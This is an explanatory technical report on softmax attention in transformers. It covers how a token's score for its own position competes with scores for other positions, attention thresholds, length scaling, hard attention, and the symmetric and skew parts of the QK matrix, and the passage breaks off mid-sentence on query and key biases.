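# Self-scores and attention thresholds in transformer softmax attention

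## What does it mean for a token to attend to itself?

A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences, and almost all large language models are transformers. A tokenizer first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the network then keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each token. Attention layers and feed-forward layers take turns updating these vectors. Feed-forward layers update each vector separately, while attention layers can also use information from other positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the architecture for machine translation, with an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder that produces the translation one token at a time. Language models in the GPT line have no encoder. They process text from left to right and predict the next token at each position.

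Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel with separate learned weights. For every token, a head divides a fixed total of attention among the token itself and the tokens before it, so the more attention goes to the token's own position, the less is left for the earlier ones.

### Two senses of "self-attention"

The "self" in "self-attention" refers to the sequence. Vaswani and colleagues define self-attention, or intra-attention, as a mechanism that relates different positions of a single sequence to compute a representation of it. In cross-attention, the tokens of one sequence attend to another sequence, as when the German tokens in a translation model attend to the English sentence. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, write both as a single algorithm with two inputs, a primary sequence and a context sequence. Using the same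 sequence for both inputs gives self-attention.

A token's attention to its own position is narrower than self-attention. It can occur only in self-attention, because in cross-attention the token is not among the positions it can attend to. Even in a self-attention head, tokens may barely attend to themselves, as when every token from the second onward attends almost entirely to the token just before it. "Attend" is used here in a technical sense, meaning that a token attends to a position to the extent that the position's vector contributes to a weighted sum.

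### One head, step by step

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's embedding, a learned vector for that vocabulary item, and the outputs of all earlier layers. Most current models rescale this vector to a standard size before a head reads it. In the formal set-up of Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, the rescaling changes the copy of the vector that enters the attention layer but not the stream itself. Below, x(i) is the vector that the head reads at position i.

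The head multiplies x(i) by three learned matrices, which yields three shorter vectors:

- a query, q(i) = W_Q x(i), which the head uses when position i is looking for information;
- a key, k(i) = W_K x(i), against which the head compares queries;
- a value, v(i) = W_V x(i), which is what position i has to pass on.

Every position produces all three, so each token has a key that its own query will meet.

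The attention score for query position i and key position j is the scaled dot product of the two vectors:

s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

Here d is the number of entries in a query or key. When j equals i, the result is the self-score. Vaswani and colleagues used d = 64, so their heads divided each dot product by 8. If the entries of q and k are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d. They suspected that large dot products would push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish and training stalls. Some later papers leave this scaling factor out of their formulas, which is harmless because the query matrix can absorb it.

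During training, a language model predicts the next token at all positions at once. The causal mask keeps each position from using later tokens, which include the one it has to predict, by setting s(i, j) to minus infinity whenever j is greater than i. The mask leaves s(i, i) unchanged. Vaswani and colleagues let each position attend to everything "up to and including that position", and Phuong and Hutter's mask admits a key position if it is less than or equal to the query position. Attending to position i doesn't reveal the token to be predicted there, because that is token i + 1, and token i is already part of the input.

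Softmax then converts the scores into attention weights:

a(i, j) = exp s(i, j) / [exp s(i, 1) + exp s(i, 2) + … + exp s(i, i)]

The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so later positions get zero weight. The remaining weights sum to one, and each is positive because its score is finite, so every token attends to itself at least a little.

Finally, the head computes the weighted sum of the values, r(i) = a(i, 1) v(1) + … + a(i, i) v(i), multiplies it by an output matrix W_O, and adds the product to the residual stream at position i. The other heads in the layer do the same, and Elhage and colleagues show that their contributions add.

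A head's attention weights form a square matrix, called the attention matrix, with a row for each query position and a column for each key position. The causal mask sets every entry above the diagonal to zero. The diagonal entries, a(1, 1), a(2, 2) and so on, are the weights that tokens place on themselves. Researchers call the pattern diagonal attention when tokens place most of their weight on themselves.

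Some papers use "score" for the numbers after softmax, which this report calls weights. Súkeník and colleagues call the matrix of these numbers the "attention score matrix", and *Exclusive Self Attention* (Zhai, 2026) in effect does the same when it describes the diagonal of the attention matrix. The distinction matters for self-scores because a score depends on only two positions, whereas a weight depends on the scores of every position in the row.

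Elhage and colleagues also rearranged the computation in a way that has become standard in interpretability research, the field that tries to work out what trained networks compute. Queries and keys never act alone, so their matrices can merge into one, the QK matrix W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, and the score becomes

s(i, j) = x(i)ᵀ W_QK x(j) / √d

The value and output matrices merge in the same way into the OV matrix, W_OV = W_O W_V, so the head's output at position i is the sum of a(i, j) W_OV x(j) over all visible positions j. The QK matrix determines which positions the head attends to, and the OV matrix determines what it writes from them. Real implementations keep the factors separate because multiplying by the merged matrices would be very slow, but the result is the same.

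A token's self-score is x(i)ᵀ W_QK x(i), with the same vector on both sides. A token need not match itself better than other tokens do, and its self-score can even be negative, because the query and the key are different projections of that vector. These projections also have far fewer dimensions than the vector itself. The small models that Elhage and colleagues studied typically had 12 heads of 64 dimensions on a residual stream of 768, so each head compared a 64-dimensional query with a 64-dimensional key.

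Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) note in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that rotary position embedding, which many recent models use to represent word order, changes the query and key projections according to position, so scores also reflect information that the residual stream does not contain. They add that explaining what causes a score is not enough to explain the attention pattern in any softmax head, because the scores at several positions compete to determine the pattern.

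### The competition with three positions

If the last token's query in a three-token sequence gives position 1 a score of 1, position 2 a score of 0, and its own position a score of 2, the exponentials are 2.718, 1 and 7.389, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each by the total gives the last row of the attention matrix, about 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665. The head's output for the last token is the average of the three value vectors under these weights, so about two thirds of the weight is on the token's own value.

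Now lower the self-score from 2 to 0 and leave everything else as it was.

| Position | Score | Weight | Score after the change | Weight after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.245 | 1 | 0.576 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.212 |
| 3 (itself) | 2 | 0.665 | 0 | 0.212 |

The exponentials now add up to 4.718, and position 1 receives more than half of the attention. The query and position 1's key are unchanged, so its score is still 1. Its weight more than doubled because another position's score fell.

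The weights of both earlier positions grew by the same factor, 11.107 / 4.718, or about 2.35. Changing the self-score always scales the other weights equally, because it affects them only through the shared denominator. The self-score therefore determines how much attention is left for the context, but not how that attention is divided. Position 1 gets 73 percent of the remaining attention both before and after the change. If the self-score kept falling without limit, the weights of the two earlier positions would approach 0.731 and 0.269.

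A change in a single weight can therefore have more than one explanation. Position 1's rise from 0.245 to 0.576 could also have come from a better match there. With the self-score still at 2, position 1 would have reached 0.576 if its own score had climbed from 1 to about 2.43. (The score needed for a given weight depends on all the other scores in the row.) But position 2 would then have fallen to about 0.05 instead of rising to 0.212, so comparing the whole row distinguishes the two explanations.

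The example also shows why the scores are divided by √d. With d = 64, scores of 1, 0 and 2 correspond to raw dot products of 8, 0 and 16. Applying softmax to the raw dot products would put more than 99.9 percent of the weight on the last token itself, leaving almost none for the two earlier tokens.

### Why the own position differs from the others

Most kinds of token that a head might attend to are sometimes absent. For example, a head that attends to earlier mentions of a name will have no match in many texts. Under a causal mask, the only positions always available to a token are the first position and its own. When a head has no match, it often places much of its weight on the first position, which researchers then call an attention sink.

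A token can always attend to itself, but the weight it gives itself may be small. If all scores in a row are equal, the token at position i gives itself a weight of 1/i, which is 0.5 for the second token and about 0.0005 for the last token of a 2,048-token text. Averaged over that text, a head with even attention would have a diagonal weight of about 0.004. Zhai measured the diagonal weights in a 1.3-billion-parameter language model with a sequence length of 2,048, averaging across heads and 1,024 random training sequences, and describes them as relatively high. This average could come from many heads that each put a little weight on the token itself or from a few heads that attend to almost nothing else, but it does suggest that a token's own position gets considerable weight in ordinary trained models.

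The first token can attend only to itself, because the mask removes every other position. The softmax therefore has a single term, and a(1, 1) = 1 whatever the self-score is. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, call this property self-concentration. In every head of every layer, the first position receives only its own value vector.

The tokenizer determines which token comes first. Many tokenizers put a special beginning-of-sequence token, BOS, in front of each text. Phuong and Hutter list it among the special tokens that designers add to the vocabulary of ordinary words and word fragments. A BOS in the first position can attend only to itself, so later tokens can't affect it, and its residual stream is the same for every text the model reads. Of the five models that Kiya and colleagues examined, the two Llama models and Mistral-7B have tokenizers that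 prepend a BOS, while Qwen2-7B and Pythia-1B do not. In those two, an ordinary token comes first, and the mask still forces it to attend to itself.

Finally, a token needs attention to get information from other positions, but not to keep its own, because the residual stream carries that forward to the next layer whatever the heads do. Elhage and colleagues remark that the residual stream could be described as an additional "identity" head, whose attention matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere and whose OV matrix changes nothing. They preferred to keep it separate because it has different properties from a real head. The most relevant difference here is that the identity head would give every token a weight of one on itself without reducing the weight given to the context.

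Zhai concludes from this that attention to a token's own features is unnecessary, since those features have a direct path to the following feed-forward layer, and harmful, since it competes with the modelling of context. The claim of harm is an empirical one about trained models. Such attention is unnecessary if its only purpose is to preserve the token, but a head that attends to self adds W_OV x(i), a transformed version of x(i), to a stream that already contains the original. Kamath and colleagues therefore count two kinds of influence between features at one position, a direct one and one that passes through attention to that same position.

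The transformed version can even cancel part of the original when it is added to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend mainly to the present token and whose OV matrices have large negative eigenvalues, so along certain directions these heads write back roughly the opposite of what they read. The researchers suggest this may be a mechanism for deleting information left by earlier layers, possibly only in some cases. The bare residual path could not do this, because it only carries the vector forward.

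## How high must a score be to win attention?

In the three-position example, position 1 needed a score of about 2.43 to reach a weight of 0.576 against a self-score of 2. The same calculation works for any row of the attention matrix and any target weight. It also shows whether the self-score or the remaining positions determine how much attention another token can get.

### The threshold formula

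Adding a constant c to every score in a row leaves the weights unchanged, because each exponential and their sum grow by the same factor, e^c, which cancels. Scores of 101, 100 and 102 therefore give the same weights as 1, 0 and 2. Whether a self-score of 3 is high or low depends on the other scores in the row. If a model adds a learned bias vector to every key, the bias shifts all of a query's scores by the same amount and so has no effect on attention, unless the model then rotates the keys according to position.

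The ratio of two weights depends only on the gap between the two scores:

a(i, j) / a(i, k) = exp[s(i, j) − s(i, k)]

A score lead of 1 gives a position 2.7 times the weight of its competitor, a lead of 3 gives 20 times, and a lead of 5 gives 148 times. Other positions affect the size of both weights but not their ratio.

To get the weight itself, divide the top and bottom of the softmax by exp s(i, j). What remains is

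a(i, j) = 1 / (1 + exp[L(i, j) − s(i, j)])

where L(i, j) is the natural logarithm of the sum of exp s(i, k) over every visible position k except j. This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes one half at zero, applied to s(i, j) − L(i, j). The quantity L(i, j) is the log-sum-exp of the competitors' scores. One can read it as the score that a single opponent would need in order to take as much attention from position j as all the actual competitors do together. It is never below the highest competing score, and never above that score plus the logarithm of the number of competitors.

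Solving for the score gives the attention threshold for a weight p:

s(i, j) = logit(p) + L(i, j), with logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]

The logit is −2.20 for 10 percent of the weight, 0 for half, 0.69 for two thirds, 2.20 for 90 percent and 4.60 for 99 percent. In the three-position example, position 1 competed with scores of 0 and 2, whose log-sum-exp is 2.13. Adding the logit of 0.576, which is 0.31, gives the 2.43 found earlier.

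The margin over self also has a simple form, because both scores come from the same query:

s(i, j) − s(i, i) = x(i)ᵀ W_QK [x(j) − x(i)] / √d

The margin depends on how x(j) and x(i) differ along the direction set by the query, and anything the two vectors have in common cancels. (With rotary position embedding, the matrix between the two vectors changes with the distance between the tokens, so the margin is still a difference of two scores but no longer factors in this way.) The second token in a text can attend only to itself and the first token, so the weight on the first token is exactly the logistic function of this margin and exceeds one half whenever the margin is positive. Later tokens can attend to more positions, so a positive margin only means that the other position gets more weight than the token itself.

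### When the self-score sets the threshold

Suppose a token can see 100 positions, made up of itself with a self-score of 3, one candidate, and 98 others that all score 0. If the candidate also scores 3, it and the token itself each get a weight of only 0.145, because the 98 others each add 1 to the softmax denominator, for a total of 98, while the token itself adds 20.1. To get half the weight, the candidate's score must equal the log-sum-exp of all the other scores, which is ln(20.1 + 98), or about 4.77. The 98 others then get 0.415 of the weight in total, and the token itself gets 0.085.

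With a self-score of 6, the token's own exponential is 403.4, and the candidate needs a score of ln(403.4 + 98), or about 6.22, to get half the attention. Most of the other half goes to the token itself, which gets 0.402, while the remaining tokens get 0.098 in total.

| Self-score | Score the candidate needs for half the weight | Margin over self | Self's share of the competition |
|---|---|---|---|
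| 0 | 4.60 | 4.60 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 4.77 | 1.77 | 0.17 |
| 4.58 | 5.28 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 6.22 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 9.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The last column also gives the rate at which the threshold rises with the self-score. At a self-score of 3, a small increase in the self-score raises the candidate's threshold by only 17 percent of that increase, while at 9 it raises the threshold by almost the full amount.

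The threshold depends mostly on the remaining positions when the self-score is well below their log-sum-exp, here ln 98, or 4.58, and mostly on the self-score when it is well above. When the two are equal, the threshold is 0.69 above both, which is the most that the smaller one can ever add. Removing the token's own position from the competition would therefore lower the candidate's threshold only from 4.77 to 4.58 if the self-score is 3, but from 6.22 to 4.58 if it is 6. A single position can also dominate the other 97. If an attention sink among the 98 scored 8, the candidate would need about 8.04, and a self-score of 3 would hardly matter.

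Attention weight rises gradually with score, so none of these thresholds is a point at which attention switches on. With the self-score at 3, the candidate's weight is 0.1 at a score of 2.57, 0.5 at 4.77 and 0.9 at 6.97. Going from 10 to 90 percent always takes 4.39 units of score, whatever the competitors' scores. Far below the threshold, each unit of score lost divides the weight by about 2.7, but the weight never reaches zero. A candidate at −10 would still get about four ten-millionths. Some replacements for softmax do have an exact cutoff. With softmax, saying that a token "won" requires choosing and stating the share of attention that counts as winning.

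### Longer texts raise the bar

If a position's n competitors all have the same score, the log-sum-exp of their scores is that score plus ln n. The position therefore needs a lead of ln n to get half the attention weight, which is 4.6 for 100 competitors and 11.5 for 100,000. Each doubling of the number of competitors adds 0.69 to the required lead. A lead of 5 gives the position 60 percent of the attention against 100 competitors, 13 percent against 1,000 and about 0.15 percent against 100,000.

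Although ln n grows slowly, it has no upper limit, whereas a trained model's scores do. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that if all scores lie within a fixed range of width δ, every weight in a row of n positions lies between e^(−δ)/n and e^δ/n. Each token's weight must therefore fall towards zero as n grows, however well the token matches, an effect they call dispersion.

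The theorem then shows that a transformer's scores lie in such a range under three assumptions: the input vectors come from a finite set, the feed-forward parts are continuous functions, and every head uses softmax over the whole input at a temperature above zero. (The temperature divides all scores before softmax, and is 1 in ordinary attention.) A finite set of inputs is bounded. Continuous functions keep it bounded, and so does attention, because a weighted average of vectors is never longer than the longest of them. The queries and keys are therefore bounded, and so are their dot products. Position embeddings that grow without limit violate the first assumption. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) uses such embeddings, or a changing temperature, to keep attention sharp at any length.

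Working out from a bound of this kind whether dispersion begins at a thousand tokens or a trillion requires actual values of δ, the spread of the scores. Veličković and colleagues measured δ by feeding a code file of about 4,000 tokens to two open models from Google. Across the heads of Gemma 2B, it ranged from 2.28 to 14.78, with an average of 5.69. In Gemma 7B, it ranged from 0.09 to 32.74, with an average of 5.82. If a query's scores span 5.69 over 4,000 positions, no single position can receive more than about 7 percent of the attention, even if it has the top score and all others have the bottom one. At a spread of 14.78, the limit is above 99.8 percent. So the scores in a typical head of these models are already too close together to concentrate attention on one token in 4,000, while the sharpest heads could do so in far longer texts.

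They also trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in a set of at most 16. It was right 98.6 percent of the time on sets of 16, but only 81.3 percent on sets of 256, 53.8 percent on sets of 1,024 and 12.4 percent on sets of 16,384. The wrong item has the top score more often in larger sets, so a temperature of zero, which puts all the weight on the top score, would sometimes make the head copy the wrong item entirely. They instead lowered the temperature by an amount that depends on how evenly the head had spread its attention. Without retraining, this raised accuracy slightly, to 57.7 percent at 1,024 items and 14.0 percent at 16,384. The benefit was clearer when they fine-tuned Gemma 2B with the adjustment in place, which improved its results on nearly all of thirty algorithmic tasks. They describe the method as ad hoc and point out that the theorem still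 applies to it.

### Scaling the scores with length

If the lead a position needs grows as ln n, a model can compensate by multiplying all its scores by a factor that also grows as ln n. *Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models* (2025) traces this idea to Su in 2021, who used it to keep the entropy of attention (a measure of how widely it spreads) stable across lengths, and to Chiang and Cholak in 2022. The version later work cites most often comes from Nakanishi's *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025), which multiplies scores by s ln n, where s is a number each head learns.

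Multiplying the scores by s·ln n turns a lead of g over n equal competitors into a lead of s·g·ln n, so the leading position's weight is 1 / (1 + n^(1 − s·g)). As the text grows, this weight approaches 1 if g is larger than 1/s and 0 if g is smaller. The lead needed before scaling is therefore about 1/s at every length.

In Nakanishi's first experiment, which did not assume a logarithm, a model with 162 million parameters learned a separate multiplier for each context size up to 1,024, and the learned values closely followed a logarithmic curve. Models then trained with the s ln n factor reached a training loss only about 0.008 lower than the standard model's. The differences were larger on texts longer than the 1,024 tokens used in training. With the factor, loss stayed low up to about 10 times that length, and the model could still retrieve a seven-digit number hidden in a context of that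 size. The standard model could retrieve the number only in short contexts, and in an example with 8,000 tokens even its best heads gave the number almost no attention.

Part of that contrast may come from the test conditions. To reach longer contexts, Nakanishi raised a constant in the rotary position embedding to 50 times its training value without further training, and the standard model then performed poorly even at short lengths. Swapping the new function into an already trained model also brought only part of the gain. However, an independent test also favored the scaling. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) tested several position encodings on retrieving a hidden passkey, with and without the scaling, and found that the scaling improved generalization to longer contexts for almost all of them.

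The factor can also be so large that each token attends mostly to itself. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, analysed a case in which every token has a self-score of 1 and gives each of the n − 1 other tokens a score of ρ, a number between 0 and 1. A factor of γ ln n multiplies all scores, so the token's self-score exceeds each of the others by γ(1 − ρ) ln n. The token needs a lead of about ln n to keep half of its attention for itself, so it keeps more than half once γ exceeds 1/(1 − ρ).

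With ρ = 0.5, this critical value is 2. At γ = 1.5, a token places 15 percent of its attention on itself among 1,000 tokens and 3 percent among a million. At γ = 2.5, it places 85 percent and 97 percent. In the limit of long texts, a γ below the critical value makes every token average over all the others, and without a residual stream all the tokens point in the same direction after one layer. Above the critical value, each token attends only to itself, so the layer moves no information between tokens. The result rests on strong simplifications: the query, key and value matrices are all the identity, and there is no causal mask. Identity matrices make every token its own best match among vectors of equal length, which need not be the case in a trained head. A second theorem allows the scores between different tokens to vary within a range and still finds a critical factor of order ln n.

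Chen and colleagues list scaling of order ln n in the Qwen language models and SWAN-GPT, and (ln n)² in YaRN, a method for extending a model's context. Scaling by ln n suits cases where one score exceeds the others by a fixed gap. But if the scores are random draws from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), the gap between the highest score and the average grows with n, and a factor of order √(ln n) is enough. *Scale-invariant Attention* (2025) derives a position-dependent scaling of this type by assuming independent Gaussian scores, and reports that a model using it generalized without further training to contexts at least 16 times longer.

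In *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined competitors that improve as the text grows. They treat the keys as random points on a sphere around a fixed query. With more keys, the nearest ones lie closer to the query and to each other, so the gap between the best match and the runner-up shrinks. The factor must then grow as n^(2/k), where k is the number of dimensions in which the keys vary. At exactly this rate, a handful of keys keep sizeable weights. If the factor grows more slowly, attention spreads over ever more keys near the query, and if it grows faster, the nearest key receives all the attention. A text a thousand times longer needs a factor about 1.25 times larger for k = 63 and about 32 times larger for k = 4. Bruno and colleagues regard the different laws as consequences of different score geometries, so the right scaling for a trained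 head depends on how its competing scores are distributed.

In some recent designs, the model learns how to scale its attention scores. *TabICLv2* (2026), a model for tabular data, uses temperature scaling to counter what the paper calls attention fading, because this is less invasive than replacing softmax. The options it describes include a factor of the form δ + β(ln n)^γ, where the network computes β and γ from the input, and a temperature that depends only on the query, not on length.

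### The hard-attention limit

As all scores are multiplied by an ever larger number c, softmax approaches a rule that picks the highest score. Doubling every score in the first case above turns the self-score of 3 into 6 and leaves the 98 others at 0, which gives the second case. There the candidate needed 6.22, or 3.11 in the original units. Tripling the original scores lowers the threshold to 3.004 in those units. In the limit, the threshold is 3, the highest competing score, and the 98 others no longer affect it.

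Theorists use this limit because it is easier to analyse than softmax, but it leaves open what happens in a tie. In *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025), unique hard attention gives all the attention to the leftmost position with the top score, while average hard attention divides it equally among all positions with that score. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021), in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, call the second kind saturated attention. Softmax approaches this second kind as the weights grow without limit, because equal scores stay equal when multiplied by the same factor. The choice matters for self-scores under a causal mask, because a token's own position is the rightmost one it can attend to. If its self-score ties for the top, that position gets no attention under unique hard attention and an equal share under average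 hard attention.

Merrill and colleagues show that the choice also affects what a network can compute. Saturated attention can average over tied positions, which amounts to counting, so a network that uses it can decide whether a string contains more ones than zeros. Earlier results had shown that networks with unique hard attention cannot do this.

How close softmax comes to hard attention depends on the gap g between the top score and the next one. Each losing position gets at most e^(−g) times the winner's weight, so with T positions, the losing ones get less than T·e^(−g) in total. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) uses a similar bound, 2T·e^(−g), on the total difference between soft and hard weights. With 1,000 positions and a gap of 10, this bound is 0.09. It assumes a unique winner and a known minimum gap, so it is useless if the top two scores can be arbitrarily close.

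On a real computer, softmax attention can exactly equal its limit, average hard attention. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) points out that this happens when the scaled gap is large enough for the exponential of minus the gap to round to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, the gap must be roughly 100, about three times the widest spread measured in Gemma 7B.

### When two thirds of the weight is enough

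A head's softmax attention need not come close to hard attention for later layers to recover exactly what the head selected. Hayakawa and Sato (2024) use this fact in *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* to prove that transformers can check whether brackets match. Their construction uses hard attention in places, so they had to show that softmax could replace it.

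Their lemma assumes that every entry of every value vector is −1, 0 or 1. Suppose the selected token has weight ρ. Each entry of the head's output is then ρ times the selected token's entry, plus an error from the other tokens of at most 1 − ρ in either direction. If the true entry is 0, the output lies between −(1 − ρ) and 1 − ρ. If it is 1, the output is at least ρ − (1 − ρ), or 2ρ − 1. These ranges don't overlap if 2ρ − 1 is greater than 1 − ρ, so ρ must exceed 2/3. By symmetry, the same threshold separates −1 from 0.

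A feed-forward layer can then round the output back to the original entries with a function that rises in steep steps. Hayakawa and Sato construct such a layer for a weight above 4/5. By the threshold formula, getting two thirds of the weight requires a score only 0.69 higher than getting one half. The candidate competing with a self-score of 3 and 98 other scores of 0 would need 5.46 instead of 4.77.

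The two-thirds threshold comes from having three permitted values. By the same argument, more than half the weight would suffice with two values, and more than 1 − 1/k with k evenly spaced values. Value vectors in trained models don't lie on such a grid, so the lemma gives no universal cutoff for them. A later layer also recovers only the value vector, not the position, so it can't distinguish two tokens with the same value. The lemma shows that suitable feed-forward weights exist, but not that training finds them.

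### Which token training selects

The formulas so far take the scores as given. In *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023) asked which token receives the most attention as a model is trained by gradient descent, the standard procedure of taking small steps that reduce the loss. Their model has one attention layer and one trainable query vector p, which does not belong to any token in the sequence. The model averages the token vectors using the attention weights, and a fixed vector v converts the average into a number whose sign should match a label of +1 or −1.

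Each token's payoff is the number the model would output from that token alone, multiplied by the correct label. (Tarzanagh and colleagues call this the token's score, but it depends on v and the label and is unrelated to the attention score.) Since the model's output is a weighted average, the output times the label cannot exceed the highest payoff. It equals that payoff only if the best token has all the weight, which softmax never allows because it gives every token some weight. If some p ranks the best token first in every training sequence, lengthening that p brings the loss arbitrarily close to its lowest possible value, but no finite p reaches it.

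The direction of p does converge. Tarzanagh and colleagues first considered the best p within each length limit. They proved that as the limit grows, the direction of this p approaches that of the shortest vector that gives the best token in every training sequence an attention score at least 1 higher than any other token in that sequence. This vector is the max-margin solution. A support vector machine uses the same principle to place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from both. The proof assumes that the loss always falls as the output improves and that each sequence has a unique best token.

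Gradient descent itself has weaker guarantees. If all the other tokens in a sequence have equal payoffs, p grows without limit, but Tarzanagh and colleagues proved convergence to the max-margin direction from any starting point only for a single training sequence. In general, training can settle on a locally optimal token, which has a higher payoff than the tokens closest to it in attention score under the corresponding max-margin solution. Depending on where it began, training may therefore not select a better token.

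Because p is not one of the tokens, this model has no self-score, so the theorem doesn't show whether a real head would learn to score other tokens above the current one. It does explain why training keeps increasing a useful token's lead, with no natural stopping point. In trained models the growth evidently stops somewhere, as the spreads in Gemma show. Veličković and colleagues suggest that it stops because noisy labels keep the weights from growing arbitrarily large, and because the gradient that would push the lower scores further down may vanish once a head is sharp.

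## What determines the score a token gives itself?

A token's self-score is xᵀ W x, where x is the vector the head reads at that token's position and W is the head's QK matrix. This omits the division by √d, which doesn't change the sign or ranking of scores. The expression is a quadratic form, meaning that every term multiplies two entries of x, so doubling x quadruples the self-score and reversing the sign of x leaves it unchanged.

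### When W is the identity

If W is the identity matrix, the score that x gives another vector y is their dot product, |x| |y| cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, and the self-score is the squared length of x. So y scores higher than x itself only if |y| cos θ is larger than |x|, which requires y to be longer than x. For example, x = (1, 0) gives itself a score of 1 and gives y = (3, 1) a score of 3. If all vectors have the same length, no other vector can score higher than x itself, and only an exact copy of x can tie with it.

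Work on associative memory shows how far ahead of the others a vector must be to retrieve itself. A Hopfield network stores patterns as vectors and recovers one of them from a query that resembles it. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, designed a version whose update rule is the same computation as attention. The stored patterns serve as both keys and values, and a constant β takes the place of 1/√d. The separation of a pattern x(i) from the others is

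Δ(i) = x(i) · x(i) − max over j ≠ i of x(i) · x(j)

If the pattern itself is the query, the first term is its self-score, and Δ(i) is that self-score minus the highest score among the other patterns. This difference is the largest margin with its sign reversed.

By the same bound as in the hard-attention limit, the other N − 1 patterns together get less than (N − 1) e^(−βΔ) of the weight. The average the network returns therefore differs from x(i) by at most 2M(N − 1) e^(−βΔ), where M is the length of the longest pattern. Ramsauer and colleagues prove a bound of this form for queries that are near the pattern but not equal to it, in which case the distance between them reduces the effective separation.

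If no pattern is well separated from the others, the network returns a result close to the mean of all of them. If a few similar patterns are well separated from the rest, the result is close to the mean of that group. For example, when a word occurs twice in a text and its two vectors are identical, their separation Δ is zero and they get equal weight.

The separation condition applies only partly to a trained head. The stored patterns correspond to keys, so Δ compares a token's key with the other keys, but the token's query is computed with a different matrix. Under the theorem, a token therefore retrieves itself only if its query is close to its own key, which an ordinary head does not guarantee.

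### The part of W that the self-score ignores

Any square matrix W is the sum of a symmetric part and a skew-symmetric part:

S = (W + Wᵀ) / 2 and A = (W − Wᵀ) / 2

S is symmetric (Sᵀ = S) and A is antisymmetric (Aᵀ = −A). Since xᵀ A x is a single number, it equals its own transpose, xᵀ Aᵀ x, which is −xᵀ A x, so it must be zero. A therefore contributes nothing to any token's self-score, which is xᵀ S x.

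The skew-symmetric part can still affect the attention weight a token gives itself by changing the token's scores for other tokens. For example, let x = (1, 0), y = (0, 1), and W have the rows (1, 2) and (0, −1).

| Score | From W | From S | From A |
|---|---|---|---|
| x for itself | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x for y | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| y for x | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| y for itself | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Under S alone, x would score y and itself equally. Adding A raises y's score by 1 when x is the query and lowers x's score by 1 when y is the query. A head can therefore use A to make one kind of token attend to another, such as surnames to first names, without making the second attend to the first or changing either self-score.

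In trained models, S is usually somewhat larger than the other part of W. In *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, O'Desky (2026) measured S's share of the sum of W's squared entries in 9,512 heads from fourteen language models. Random query and key matrices would give a share of just over half. Depending on the model, 76 to 99 percent of heads exceeded that baseline.

The training task also affects how symmetric W becomes. Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, compared decoder-only models, which predict the next token from the earlier ones, with encoder-only models such as BERT, which fill in missing tokens from both sides. The encoder-only models had more symmetric QK matrices across text, vision and audio. This is because whenever one token helps to predict another, the training update adds a multiple of the product of their vectors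 to W. Bidirectional training uses each token of a pair as context for the other, so the two contributions roughly mirror each other, while left-to-right training uses only the earlier token as context.

A large symmetric part doesn't by itself mean high self-scores, because S can push them in either direction.

### Positive and negative eigenvalues

A symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which it only stretches or reverses a vector. The factor for each direction is a real number, the eigenvalue. If u(k) is the k-th eigenvector, with length one, and λ(k) its eigenvalue, then

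xᵀ S x = λ(1) [u(1) · x]² + λ(2) [u(2) · x]² + …

Because the squares are never negative, a positive eigenvalue never lowers the self-score and a negative one never raises it. Each eigenvalue's effect depends on its magnitude and on how far the token's vector extends along the corresponding eigenvector. Two heads with identical eigenvalues can therefore give the same token very different self-scores if their eigenvectors point in different directions.

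The score that S gives to another vector y replaces each square with the product [u(k) · x] [u(k) · y], which can have either sign. A head can therefore score related tokens above the token itself. Suppose one direction represents the category "animal" and has an eigenvalue of 1, while two others represent the words "dog" and "cat" and have eigenvalues of −2. Let "dog" be (2, 1, 0) and "cat" be (2, 0, 1). Then "dog" gives itself a score of 4 − 2 = 2 but gives "cat" a score of 4, because the two words share only the category direction. A color word with no component in any of the three directions gets 0.

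A short calculation shows when two tokens can each prefer the other to themselves. Adding the margin of y over x for the query x to the margin of x over y for the query y gives

[s(x, y) − s(x, x)] + [s(y, x) − s(y, y)] = −(y − x)ᵀ S (y − x)

again leaving out √d. If S had no negative eigenvalues, the right-hand side could never be positive, so at most one of the two tokens could score the other above itself. Mutual preference requires negative eigenvalues that outweigh the positive ones along the difference between the two vectors. For "dog" and "cat" this difference is (0, −1, 1), and the right-hand side is 4, which is the sum of two margins of 2. With the identity matrix it is minus the squared distance, so a longer vector can outscore a shorter one, but the two can't outscore each other.

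In the special case where a model uses one matrix for both queries and keys, W is the shared projection times its own transpose (*NoiseFormer*, 2026). A token's self-score is then the squared length of its query, so it cannot be negative.

### What biases change

Many older models, GPT-2 among them, add a learned bias vector to each query and key. If b_Q and b_K are these vectors, the full dot product is

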